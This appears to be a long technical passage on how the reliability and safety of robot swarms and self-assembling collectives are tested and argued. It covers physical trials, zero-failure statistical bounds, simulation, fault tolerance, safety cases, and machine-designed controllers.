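A cautious planner has to assume that a module could get stuck anywhere, but only trials with real machines show how often that happens. Trials can also reveal effects that nobody thought to model. But they are slow and expensive, so researchers run few of them, and a few successes don't rule out a fairly high failure rate.

### A thousand Kilobots

In 2014, the full swarm of 1,024 Kilobots assembled into two different shapes, each in about 12 hours. The designers ran 11 more trials with smaller groups, including ten in which about 100 robots formed the same rectangle. All 13 trials produced the intended shape, and nobody had to recharge or reprogram a robot during a trial.

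The designers used a camera to find each robot's true position and compared it with the coordinates the robot had calculated for itself. Small errors by individual robots had warped whole shapes or left defects in the packing. The ten rectangles were about equally accurate, but the robots packed together differently each time.

The trials also produced two effects that idealized models don't predict. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots, and the starting group eroded unevenly. Robots following its edge accidentally pushed parked ones, which created sharp corners. These corners caused more collisions, which made the edge increasingly ragged.

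In a small group, a person can find and correct a robot that always drifts to one side, but with a thousand robots this takes too long. Rare faults also become more common as the group grows. If each robot had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a motor failure during a run, at least one robot would fail in about 1% of runs with ten robots and about 64% of runs with 1,024.

In *Programmable Self-Disassembly for Shape Formation in Large-Scale Robot Collectives*, Gauci, Nagpal and Rubenstein formed shapes with 714 or 725 Kilobots by having the unneeded robots leave. The robots start in a packed block and work out their coordinates from three seed robots. Those outside the target shape then drive off, steering toward or away from a lamp.

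No robot should leave until all of them have coordinates. Each robot therefore broadcasts a number, which is 0 if the robot has no coordinates yet and otherwise one more than the lowest number among its neighbors. A single 0 keeps all the numbers low. Once no robot is broadcasting 0, the numbers climb past a preset limit and the robots begin to leave.

In one of the three trials, a robot's battery ran down, and two robots next to it never worked out their coordinates. The researchers removed the two by hand because they would have held up more than 700 others forever. Gauci and colleagues suggest waiting for a high percentage of the robots instead of all of them.

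The three finished shapes contained 2% to 4% more robots than planned, because some robots with low batteries or faulty parts failed to leave. Removal was still much faster than assembly. A wrench shape took about six hours to assemble and came out bent, but it took about 40 minutes to form by removal and was nearly straight. The 40 minutes appear to exclude about 50 minutes that the robots spent finding their coordinates and agreeing to start, so the whole process probably took about an hour and a half.

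### What thirteen successes prove

Suppose that every trial has the same chance p of failing, and that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This p is called the 95% upper bound. At any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

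| Successes with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 13 Kilobot trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about one in five. To lower the bound to 0.1% with the full swarm, the designers would need almost 3,000 successful runs. At 12 hours each, those runs would take about four years of continuous operation.

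Even the 21% is only a rough guide, because the 13 trials used different shapes and very different numbers of robots rather than repeating one experiment. Ten trials with small rectangles are weak evidence about a swarm of 1,024 robots, where rare faults are much more likely to occur, and only two trials tested that size. The trials probably weren't independent either, since they used the same design and software and presumably many of the same robots. A flaw that all the robots share could stay hidden in every trial and then appear on a different table.

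The bound also depends on what counts as failure. A warped shape counted as a success here, but might not if it had to fit into something.

### TERMES robots at work

Werfel and colleagues had one TERMES robot build a staircase of three blocks ten times in a row, which took four hours. They recorded how often each action failed:

| Action | Attempts | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 36 | 0 |
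| Attach a block at ground level | 20 | 2 |
| Attach a block on top of the structure | 10 | 1 |
| Detect the entry point | 41 | 5 |
| Align on top of a block | 342 | 1 |
| Turn 90 degrees on top of a block | 240 | 4 |
| Detect the edge of a block | 36 | 2 |

A robot that misses the entry point only has to make an extra lap around the structure. The researchers corrected other small errors by hand. Six times they had to put the robot back on the ground and reset it. The causes were an unreported low battery, dust on a sensor, an internal communication fault, a fall from the structure, and two cases in which the robot misjudged where the structure ended. Petersen lists a seventh serious error, a badly placed block.

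The proof for TERMES assumes that robots place every block correctly, but in this test about 10% of placements failed. If each placement independently had a 10% chance of failing, a robot would place eight blocks in a row correctly about 43% of the time, and 50 in a row about 0.5% of the time. In a separate demonstration, three robots built an eight-block trident in 31 minutes without an error, but this is weak evidence that they could build something much larger.

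The damage depends on where an error happens. A robot that falls off doesn't obstruct the others, but one that gets stuck on the structure can block the robots behind it. A misplaced block that creates a cliff closes that route for every robot, although a structure with several routes may lose only one part. The robots can't sense whether they have attached a block successfully, and Petersen says future work should make the construction algorithm itself tolerate such errors.

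Petersen also tested some of the actions separately. In one test, a robot walked over a structure repeatedly and made 244 turns without an error, which gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on the failure rate. In the staircase test, 4 of 240 turns failed (about 1.7%). In another separate test, a robot placed a block correctly in all 20 attempts, but 3 of the 30 placements in the staircase test failed. Chance could explain both differences, but the full job may also have been harder, since the robot had to leave the structure, find its way back and climb on again. An action that is reliable when tested alone may therefore be less reliable in a job that combines many actions.

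### Thousands of runs in simulation

Simulation makes large samples practical. The bound that Kotay and Rus calculated for their cube-building rules is the formula above with 0.01% in place of 5%.

A larger collective doesn't need more runs for the same confidence, but each run takes longer to compute. For one layer of the cube, 100,000 runs took less than an hour with nine modules and more than 38 hours with 64. For layers of 81 and 100 modules, Kotay and Rus did only 7,000 runs each. All succeeded, which gives 99.9% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the possible orders of events lead to failure.

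The statistical method matters more for their hole-repair rules, because their program for checking every order couldn't handle the timing those rules use. They ran 7,000 simulations for each of 15 combinations of hole position and number of layers. Every run sealed the hole, but in 3 of the 7,000 runs for one combination, a gap remained two layers below the top. A sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 65% chance of missing this outcome.

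These bounds apply only to behavior the simulator can produce. If the simulated modules don't have batteries, for example, no number of runs will show the effect of a dead one.

*Huddle* (2026) uses two levels of simulation to test a method for assembling shapes. In the simpler one, robots appear instantly in open positions, which checks the method's logic but not the robots' movement. It was run on 40,000 random shapes, the largest with more than 250 robots. The other simulation includes physics, and 107 robots had to form an ornate letter H. They finished within a simulated hour in 28 of 30 runs, and in each of the other two, one robot was still missing. That robot might have arrived later, so these runs don't prove that the method can deadlock. If both count as failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 20%.

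Adding physics to a simulator doesn't guarantee that it gives the right probabilities. In trials of robots for a cloakroom, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) found that results differed between two simulators and between simulation and real robots. The difference between simulated and physical robots' behavior, called the *reality gap*, is a particular concern when a program designs the robots' rules in a simulator.

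Large physical trials are still difficult, so *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) tests the effect of swarm size in simulation. The Kilobot trials of 2014 were far larger than the 2026 trials with seven quadrilateral modules and eight swarm robots. *Ultralight, strong, and self-reprogrammable mechanical metamaterials* (Gregg and Cheung, 2024) presents hardware in which two types of robot assemble and rearrange structural blocks.

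### Why adding robots can make a swarm less reliable

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested the common assumption that a swarm is reliable because it has spare robots. Their ten small wheeled robots ran a modified version of the alpha algorithm and had to stay together while travelling to an infrared beacon.

Each robot detects only whether the beacon's light reaches it or another robot blocks the light, so it cannot tell which direction the beacon is in. Robots in the light keep slightly farther from their neighbors than robots in the shade do, and this difference slowly moves the whole group toward the beacon. In trials, this movement required at least five robots.

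The simplest reliability model therefore says that the swarm works as long as at least k of its N robots work, with k = 5 and N = 10. If a robot runs for an average of T hours before it fails, the chance that it is still working after t hours is q = e^(−t/T). The chance that the swarm is still working is

R(t) = Σ C(N, i) qⁱ (1 − q)^(N−i), summed from i = k to N

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i robots are still working. Bjerknes and Winfield set T to eight hours, a figure from a study of 13 other robots. The model then gives the swarm about a 99.5% chance of still working after 100 minutes, 84% after four hours and 29% after eight.

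In this model, spare robots always help. But it treats a failed robot as merely absent, and some failed robots do active harm. If a robot loses all power, the others go around it like any other obstacle. If only its motors fail, it keeps signaling, so the others try to stay near it and it holds the swarm back like an anchor. Bjerknes and Winfield caused both kinds of failure on purpose, with ten runs for each case, and measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get away:

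| Failure | Average time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors but working signals | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors but working signals | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

Healthy robots sometimes stayed behind too. With two anchors, as many as three did.

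Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated how long larger swarms would need to get clear of a failed robot. The width of a swarm of N robots grows with √N, so a larger swarm has farther to travel. Its speed is proportional to 1/√N, so the time it needs grows in proportion to N. From the 879 seconds for ten robots, they estimated about 88 seconds per robot.

Larger swarms take longer to get away, so more of their robots can fail in the meantime. Based on the trials, Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a swarm can recover if no more than 10% of its robots have failed. Ten robots need about 15 minutes to get away, and on average 3% of them fail in that time. Forty robots need nearly an hour, and on average 11% fail, which exceeds the assumed limit. In the model, a swarm of 40 has only about a 50% chance of recovering. If each robot lasts 24 hours instead of eight, the size at which a swarm is 90%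 reliable rises from 20 robots to 70.

The exact numbers are uncertain because they are extrapolated from ten robots, the model treats every failure as the worst kind, and the 10% limit might be different in a larger swarm. The general argument is stronger. If recovery takes longer as a swarm grows, and each robot remains as likely to fail, failures will eventually happen faster than the swarm can recover from them. This doesn't apply to tasks that each robot can do alone, because a failed robot need not slow the others.

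Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need an active way to detect and isolate faulty robots, like an immune system. The success of a swarm of 1,024 Kilobots, in which neighbors monitored one another for faults, supports this. Detecting faults early may also help. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports that, in almost every case tested, fixing gradual faults before they hindered the swarm worked at least about as well as reacting afterward.

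When robots have different jobs, whether the group can continue its mission depends on which robots survive as well as how many. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) describes five physical trials of random permanent failures in a group of eight robots, some flying and some on the ground. In one trial, both flying robots failed, and the ground robots couldn't continue the mission without them.

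### Searching for failures automatically

When a swarm fails, the cause may be hard to guess. *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024) points out that the robots may have poor sensors, move too fast or be too numerous, so adding robots does not reliably help. The paper uses fast simulations to map which combinations of settings work before anyone tries them on hardware.

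Other programs search for failures. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) describes *fuzz testing*, in which a program generates many random or partly random inputs and checks for crashes, timeouts and other errors. The program can use feedback from earlier tests to choose later ones.

Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017), in *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, compared guided and random searches. Ten simulated robots had to cross a six-meter square together, from one corner to the opposite one. Each test was an arrangement of obstacles that left at least one clear path. The guided search worked as follows:

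1. Generate 20 random arrangements and simulate the swarm in each.
2. Score each arrangement from 0 to 1, with higher scores if the robots face different directions, split up or fail to arrive.
3. Combine parts of the highest-scoring arrangements and make small random changes.
4. Simulate the swarm in the new arrangements, drop the lowest-scoring ones and repeat.

Wei and colleagues sorted the failures into 20 types by the speed and direction of the group that broke away. With 8,000 simulations each, the guided search found 17 types, including all nine that the random search found.

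This is good evidence that guidance helps. The 17 failure types are ranges of speed and angle, so one fault could produce several of them, and the algorithm may have had fewer than 17 separate faults. The failures weren't especially obscure, since researchers already knew that the flocking algorithm behind the test couldn't always keep the swarm together.

A guided search also can't measure how often a swarm will fail in normal use, because it deliberately picks difficult conditions. Even if half of its tests end in failure, the real failure rate could be tiny. Random runs are better for estimating the rate if they resemble the conditions the robots will face. A guided search that finds no failures is encouraging, but the zero-failure formula doesn't apply to it because the tests weren't chosen at random.

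Later tools have found errors in several published swarm algorithms. One found 42 logic errors in four drone algorithms, and the algorithms' developers confirmed all of them. *RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested three algorithms and reports that its search was on average about 18% more effective and 38% more efficient than the best earlier method. It also reproduced some of the failures with real drones, so at least those were not artifacts of the simulator.

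## Combining the evidence into a safety case

No method described so far can show by itself that a collective is safe to use around people. A *safety case* uses the results of several methods as evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, note that regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require safety cases.

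### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with one broad claim, such as "this swarm is safe enough to run the cloakroom at a public event". Engineers divide it into narrower claims, perhaps one for each hazard, until they can support each directly with evidence. They also state the context, such as the size of the room and the number of robots, and any assumptions, such as a dry floor. Many draw the argument as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation*, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and the reasons for dividing a claim in a particular way.

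A safety case usually has to argue that its evidence supports its claims. Suppose a model checker reports that no robot ever blocks the fire exit. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) write in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that the engineers must also show that the formula they checked captures the intended requirement and that the model represents the real robots and their surroundings. If the engineers rely on tests, they must show that they ran enough of them, that the results are trustworthy and that the test setup resembled the real one. Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal methods for autonomous systems with caution, and only in combination with testing.

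Researchers often do not test robot collectives in the surroundings where they are meant to operate. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* surveyed 330 recent conference papers on swarms and multi-robot systems. Only 8% included any outdoor experiments, and only 1% tested more than three drones.

### The six stages of AERoS

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama and Wilson, 2023) proposes a process for building a safety case for a swarm's emergent behavior. It adapts AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on components built with machine learning. The paper's example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

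1. **Scope.** The engineers describe the robots, the surroundings and the expected group behavior. They identify hazards and decide which safety requirements apply to the swarm as a whole.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn those requirements into measurable limits, for normal operation, for operation with faults and for the worst acceptable case.
3. **Data.** They decide which conditions the tests must cover and what counts as success. For example, a box counts as delivered only if all four feet are in the delivery area and no robot is touching it.
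4. **Behavior design.** They write or evolve rules for individual robots and test whether the group performs its job.
5. **Verification.** They check the resulting behavior against the safety requirements, with a method that suits each one. A simulator may suit a broken wheel, while a probabilistic model may suit the time robots spend standing still.
6. **Deployment.** They install the rules on the real robots, record how the real setting may differ from the tests, and run realistic trials in which someone can shut down the whole swarm.

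Each stage adds a part to the safety argument, and engineers who find a problem at any stage may have to return to an earlier one. The order is sensible, but Abeywickrama and Wilson had not yet worked through the whole process for any swarm, so there is little evidence of how well it works.

### From a hazard to a measurable requirement

Suppose a robot's wheel motor fails, its neighbors get stuck behind it, and the group blocks a route that people need. The requirement "The swarm shall not block important routes" is too vague to test. Abeywickrama and Wilson instead require that fewer than 10% of the robots be stationary outside the delivery area at any time. A robot counts as stationary if it hasn't moved for 10 seconds. A second requirement limits how much this percentage may rise when half the robots have lost half their wheel motors. A third sets the worst acceptable case at 20%.

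An engineer can now measure whether the swarm complies, but the limit's effect depends on the swarm's size. In a swarm of five, one stationary robot is 20% of the swarm, so none may stop for long. In a swarm of 100, nine may stop, and all nine could be in front of the fire exit. The swarm therefore also needs a requirement about where robots may go.

Some requirements depend on assumptions about people. Robots must stay below 0.25 meters per second within 3 meters of a guest, so they need to know where guests are. Another requirement therefore limits the swarm to places where people carry devices that report their location. Abeywickrama and Wilson tested every requirement except this one in a simulator. If a guest left the device at home, the robots might not slow down, and the simulations did not measure how often this would happen.

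### Five robots and a fire exit

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* tests two of these requirements in a cloakroom 3.7 meters square. Five robots, each 25 centimeters wide, wander at random in search of three carriers, the platforms that hold the coats. When a robot finds a carrier, it lifts it from below and keeps wandering until it reaches the deposit area along one wall. Each run lasts 200 seconds.

A red zone of 85 by 185 centimeters covers the area by the fire exit, and no robot may enter it. An amber zone 50 centimeters wide surrounds the red zone and may hold at most one robot at a time.

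The researchers examined the swarm at four levels:

- **Simple simulation, 1,000 runs.** The robots recognized every object perfectly, and carriers disappeared after delivery.
- **Detailed simulation, 10 runs.** This simulator included friction, collisions and more realistic noise, and ran the same control code as the physical robots.
- **Physical trials, 5 runs.** Cameras tracked reflectors on top of the robots.
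- **Formal models.** The researchers fitted models to the data from each simulator and checked about 55 properties with PRISM, the model checker that Konur and colleagues used for foraging robots.

To build a formal model from the simple simulation, the researchers took one sample per simulated second and averaged the 1,000 runs. They calculated the probability that a robot was searching, picking up a carrier, dropping one off, or avoiding an obstacle during one of those tasks. They then sorted the probabilities into five levels to keep the model small. Among other properties, they checked the probability that a robot enters the red zone within a given number of time steps.

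Every level found the rule broken. In the model fitted to the simple simulation, PRISM produced a run that breaks it at step 11, or about 11 seconds after the start. The detailed simulation and the physical trials gave these average times:

| Situation | Detailed simulation | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
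| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

(When preparing data for the formal models, the researchers counted a robot in the red zone as being in the amber zone too. The detailed-simulation figures don't seem to follow that rule, because the two amber times add up to less than the red time.)

The physical figures are uncertain. The robots move at random, so five runs could easily give an unusual average. The cameras also lost robots that were underneath carriers, once for 22.8 seconds, and between 79% and 90% of position data was available. Filling a gap with the nearest known position could overstate or understate the time in the red zone.

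### What agreement between the levels proves

One good recording of a physical robot in the red zone is enough to show that the swarm breaks the rule. The simulations add evidence that the problem isn't limited to one set of hardware, and they let the designers try out repairs with little effort. The researchers suggest placing a Bluetooth beacon at the exit and programming the robots to avoid it.

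But this failure was easy to find. The robots had no rule for avoiding the exit, and the tape on the floor was only for the observers. The red zone takes up about 11% of the room. If five robots were spread over the floor at random, at least one would be in the zone about 46% of the time, or roughly 90 seconds in each run. The study is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would find a subtle fault.

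Agreement between the levels would also be weaker evidence if they had all found the swarm safe. Suppose the designers add the beacon, and the simulated robots always receive its signal. If no simulated robot enters the red zone, a formal model fitted to those runs contains no violation either, and an exhaustive check in PRISM would find none. But a real beacon might have a flat battery. Five successful physical trials would help, but would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

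Averaging can hide dangers even when the simulator produces them. If all five robots jam the exit in half the runs and none goes near it in the other half, the average is 2.5 robots at the exit. The same average could also come from a swarm that has two or three robots there in every run. A model built from the average would be the same for both swarms, so even an exhaustive check in PRISM couldn't distinguish them.

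The published results suggest that the PRISM check added little to the fire-exit finding, because PRISM seems to have returned a number that the researchers had put in. In the model fitted to the detailed simulation, a robot is in the red zone in 46 states, or 23% of the total. That implies 200 states, one for each second of a run. The average time in the red zone measured in the simulation was also 46 seconds.

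The formal work was more useful elsewhere. It showed that the robots in the simple simulation spent more time avoiding obstacles than doing their jobs, which could lead to livelock. The verifiers also noticed that this simulation had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one.

### When evidence isn't independent

Two pieces of evidence are independent if an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) gives an example in which tests and formal verification each independently increase confidence that a system is fit for use. Assuming independence is reasonable if the formal model comes from the robots' program and the tests use real robots, but not if the model comes from the test data.

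Suppose two checks each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If they are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1%. Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from a mistaken assumption they share, such as that a beacon is perfect. The chance that both miss the fault rises to about 5%, so a safety case that assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of five.

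Dependence has the opposite effect when a safety case needs several claims to be true at once. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) multiplies the confidence in each claim if the claims are independent, and recommends another method if they aren't. Ten independent claims with 95% confidence each give about 60% confidence that all ten are true. If the claims tend to be true or false together, the correct figure could be as high as 95%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that, with multiplication, adding any uncertain claim also lowers the overall confidence. A more thorough safety case can therefore score worse than a careless one.

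Dependence between checks is often hard to quantify, but engineers can still ask what each check shares with the others. In the cloakroom, all four levels used the same red zone, so if it is too small for a crowd leaving in a hurry, every result is wrong in the same way. The setup also included robots, carriers and walls but no guests. More runs at any level would not fix either problem.

Engineers can also leave some evidence out when they build a model, then use that evidence to test the model's predictions. The physical trials served this purpose because the researchers had not fitted the formal models to them. Compared with the physical results, the detailed simulation's figure for time in the red zone was more than a third too low, at least for those five runs. If the rule had allowed a robot to block the exit for up to 60 seconds on average, the simulated swarm would have passed and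 the physical one would have failed.

### Approving a system that later changes

Most safety cases describe a system as it is when someone approves it. A self-reconfiguring robot may have a different shape a minute later, and an update may give it different rules. Existing guidance covers parts of this problem:

| Guidance | Does it cover swarms? | Does it cover changes after approval? |
|---|---|---|
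| AERoS (2023) | Yes | It leaves out individual robots that learn |
| AMLAS (journal version, 2025) | No, it covers machine-learning components | Engineers repeat the deployment stage after each update |
| SACE, version 1.1 (2026) | No, it focuses on individual systems | It leaves out safety work after deployment |
| Safety Critical Systems Club objectives (2022) | Mostly individual machines | It has two objectives for software that adapts |

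None of the four gives a procedure for approving a collective that changes its own structure. Abeywickrama and Wilson also wrote in 2023 that the international robot standards they reviewed covered individual robots but not swarm-level safety.

AMLAS deals mainly with models that engineers train on labeled examples before use. Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to monitor such a model so that its safety requirements and evidence remain valid throughout its life. SACE requires engineers to consider what happens when a system leaves its intended operating conditions, which could include entering an unplanned configuration. But it does not explicitly address the extra risks of several autonomous systems working together.

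The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, comes closest to addressing the problem. Its two objectives are to prevent inappropriate or unauthorized adaptations and to ensure that the software behaves appropriately before, during and after an adaptation, including one that fails partway. The club suggests testing each new version in a fixed set of situations, but warns that a change that helps in common situations may cause harm in rare ones. Both objectives concern software, but the second would apply equally well to a changing structure, since the crawling module overloaded its arm only partway through the move.

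The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems (v2.0)* (2026) describes tools for justifying the safety of complex systems throughout their lives, on the grounds that traditional tools can't adequately analyze emergent behavior. In *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications* (2026), Hauert, who also worked on the cloakroom study, writes that researchers still need to develop systematic ways to engineer emergent behavior.

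Even a small collective has too many configurations for people to approve each one. They could approve a short list of configurations and the routes between them, but the robot would lose much of its flexibility. Or they could approve a fixed monitor that must check every change, as the assembled arm checks each motion. The safety case would then depend on the monitor, its model of the robot and the safety of its fallback.

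*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) applies the monitor idea to drones. A safety monitor on separate hardware enforces limits on the less predictable swarm software, so the monitor has to meet a stricter aviation standard than the software. The paper calculates that the swarm could keep the chance of a hazardous failure below one in ten million per hour if the monitor's coverage, presumably the share of dangerous conditions it catches, is above 99.91%. The monitor has yet to be tested on representative hardware.

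How much of a safety case remains valid after a change depends on what changed. The TERMES proof covers every admissible shape, so a user who picks a new target only has to run the compiler again. A new rule for placing blocks would require a new proof. With a new gripper, the proof might still hold, but the engineers would have to remeasure how often the robots place a block correctly.

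## Robots and rules designed by machines, and robots that build robots

A collective with a new rule needs a new proof or new tests, whether a person or a program wrote the rule. Programs can now write rules much faster than people can check them. How much checking remains depends on how the program produces the rules. Some programs search for rules that score well in simulation, some assemble rules from behaviors that people have written, and some derive rules from a logical specification.

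### Searching for a high score

*Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms* describes a typical search for a controller, in this case for robots that communicate by leaving marks. Each robot's controller is a small neural network that links 61 inputs directly to 7 outputs through 427 weighted connections. Each weight sets how strongly an input affects an output. The search tunes the weights much as Wei and colleagues' guided search refined its obstacle arrangements. It simulates a swarm with each controller, keeps the controllers that score best on the mission, and makes slightly altered copies of them. It repeats this until it reaches the permitted number of simulations.

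This avoids the backward problem, because nobody has to work out what each robot should do to produce the group behavior. But the search selects controllers only by their score, so if the score counts delivered items and ignores collisions, it can select a controller that makes the robots collide often. It's also hard to tell from 427 numbers what the robots will do in situations the simulations didn't include.

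### Assembling ready-made behaviors

AutoMoDe, a family of methods developed by Francesca, Birattari and colleagues, gives the search much less freedom. People write a set of simple behaviors once, such as "walk at random", "go toward the light" and "stop". They also write conditions for switching between them, such as "the floor is black" or "few robots are nearby". A program called Chocolate then combines these pieces into a state machine and tunes a few settings, including the probability of each switch. To gather robots on a black patch, for example, it could have them switch from "walk at random" to "stop" when the floor is black.

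In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested Chocolate against several methods that evolve neural networks. Every method designed controllers for the same five missions, with the same simulator and number of simulation runs. The researchers ran each method ten times per mission and tested the resulting controllers on 20 physical e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots. The comparison also included robots that moved at random.

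In simulation, the neural networks did about as well as Chocolate's state machines, and sometimes better. On the physical robots, every neural method did significantly worse than Chocolate and only slightly better than random movement. The more advanced methods had no advantage over the simplest one.

The physical robots tended to get stuck together, mostly against the walls, whereas the simulated ones slid past each other. Small differences between individual robots also distorted paths that had been smooth in simulation. Hasselmann and colleagues still consider the simulator reasonably faithful, because the random walk performed about the same in both settings. That is weak evidence, since a random walk hardly depends on details such as friction. Chocolate provides better evidence, because it used the same simulator and still produced controllers that worked.

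Hasselmann and colleagues blame *overfitting*, in which the search exploits peculiarities of the simulator that don't exist in the real world. Chocolate is less prone to this because it can only rearrange and adjust existing behaviors, but it also can't produce a behavior that those pieces don't allow.

### Testing designs in an altered simulator

If a controller depends on peculiarities of one simulator, it should also do badly in a different simulator. A designer could therefore look for weak controllers without using any robots. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, tested this idea on 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, all of which had already run on physical e-pucks. They ran each controller in the simulator that had produced it and in altered versions with different amounts of noise in the sensors and motors. They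 calculated the error of each prediction as

error = ((predicted score − real score) / real score)²

An error of 1 means, for example, that the predicted score was twice the real one. The table gives the median errors for the original simulator and for one fixed altered version.

| Controllers | Original simulator | Altered simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Evolved neural networks | Almost 26 | 1.0 |
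| Assembled from ready-made behaviors | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Designed by people | 0.08 | 0.06 |

For the neural networks, an error of 26 corresponds to a prediction about six times too high. The altered simulator lowered the prediction to about twice the real score, which is much better but still poor. It made little difference for the other controllers, whose scores the original simulator already predicted fairly well.

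Designers also want to know which of two controllers will work better. This is difficult because one controller can beat another in simulation but lose to it on real robots, a problem called *rank inversion* that *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018) describes. The original simulator picked the better of two controllers only 47% of the time, and the altered one managed 54%. The altered simulator was right 67% of the time when the controllers came from different families, such as a neural network and a state machine, but only 46% of the time when they came from the same family. Designers can therefore use it to predict that a neural network is likely to do worse than expected on real robots, but not to choose between two neural networks.

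Using random alterations instead of the fixed one gave an error of 0.41 with one sample and about 0.30 with the median of 50 samples. Taking 500 samples was no better.

One might conclude that the altered simulator is simply more realistic, and that designers should use it from the start. Ligot and Birattari tested this by designing 80 new controllers, half in each simulator, and running them on 20 physical robots. They compared Chocolate with EvoStick, a basic method for evolving neural networks:

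| Method | Average drop after design in the original simulator | Average drop after design in the altered simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 29% | 25% |
| EvoStick | 81% | 86% |

Changing the simulator made no clear difference to either method. EvoStick's controllers lost most of their performance whichever simulator produced them, which is good evidence of overfitting. An altered simulator is useful because the search has not fitted controllers to it. If designers repeatedly used it to select controllers, it would probably become a less useful test.

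Ligot and Birattari expect such tests to reduce the number of physical trials but not replace them. The tests predict mission scores, which may reveal little about rare accidents.

### Deriving rules from a specification

In *synthesis*, the designer writes down the required properties, and a program derives rules that satisfy them or finds that no such rules exist. In one method for swarms, the user divides the floor into regions, specifies which ones connect, and writes the requirements in temporal logic, the notation that model checkers use. For five regions called A to E, the requirements might be:

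- The whole swarm repeatedly meets in A.
- Every robot repeatedly visits E, though not necessarily at the same time as the others.
- At least one robot repeatedly visits B.
- Robots never occupy B and E at the same time.
- No robot ever enters D.

The program first plans for the whole swarm to go from A to B, E, C and back to A. This plan would meet every requirement if the swarm could jump from one region to another. But while the swarm moves from B to E, some robots will be in each, which violates the fourth requirement. The program checks each move for such in-between arrangements, forbids the unsafe moves and searches again. In the new plan, the swarm goes from A to C, then to E, and back to C, where it splits. One group goes to A and the other to B, and then both meet in A.

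The program next calculates the smallest number of robots that can carry out the plan. Some plans are impossible for any finite swarm, such as one that keeps sending robots out of a region that none can return to. If the plan is feasible, the program divides it into a separate set of instructions for each group.

The groups may move at different speeds, so one could still be in E when the other reaches B. To prevent this, the program makes the groups wait for each other in C after they leave E. It adds only enough waiting points to meet the safety requirements, and finds them without listing every possible order of events.

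The resulting instructions satisfy the specification by construction, and each group can contain any number of robots. But the guarantee assumes that the map is correct and never changes, that each group stays together, and that the robots' motors and steering carry out the instructions correctly. If a group breaks down before reaching a waiting point, the others could wait forever.

The number of regions limits the method much more than the number of robots. Each region can be occupied or empty, so 16 regions have 65,536 possible patterns and 32 have more than four billion. In tests on a four-by-four grid with five safety requirements and three regions to occupy at once, finding the overall plan took 1.7 to 78 seconds. The slowest case needed 22 rounds of searching and forbidding unsafe moves.

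This makes the method better suited to moving groups between rooms than to assembling shapes. Specifying a shape exactly would require making every lattice cell a region, and even a small structure would then have too many patterns.

The plans also need a lower layer that turns "go to C" into wheel movements. Chen, Moarref and Kress-Gazit (2018) generated this layer automatically and demonstrated it on several physical swarms with two types of robot. The controllers ensure that robots avoid collisions, but Chen and colleagues claim only to mitigate deadlocks, not to guarantee against them. *Distributed Control of Robotic Swarms from Reactive High-level Specifications*, by Chen, Sun and Kress-Gazit, extends synthesis to tasks in which the swarm must react to events around it. A program still computes the overall plan centrally, but the robots divide the positions through an auction with their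 neighbors.

### Controllers written by language models

A language model can write a controller from instructions in ordinary language, so the user doesn't need to define a score or write a formula. But the instructions may be vague, and the code comes without a proof that it is correct.

*GenSwarm* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses several language models in a chain. One extracts constraints from the user's request, such as a minimum distance between robots. Others plan the program, write its functions and check each function against the constraints. Ordinary software then checks the code for errors that would stop it from running. After a simulated run, another model uses video of the run to assess whether the robots did the job. A person can also ask for changes.

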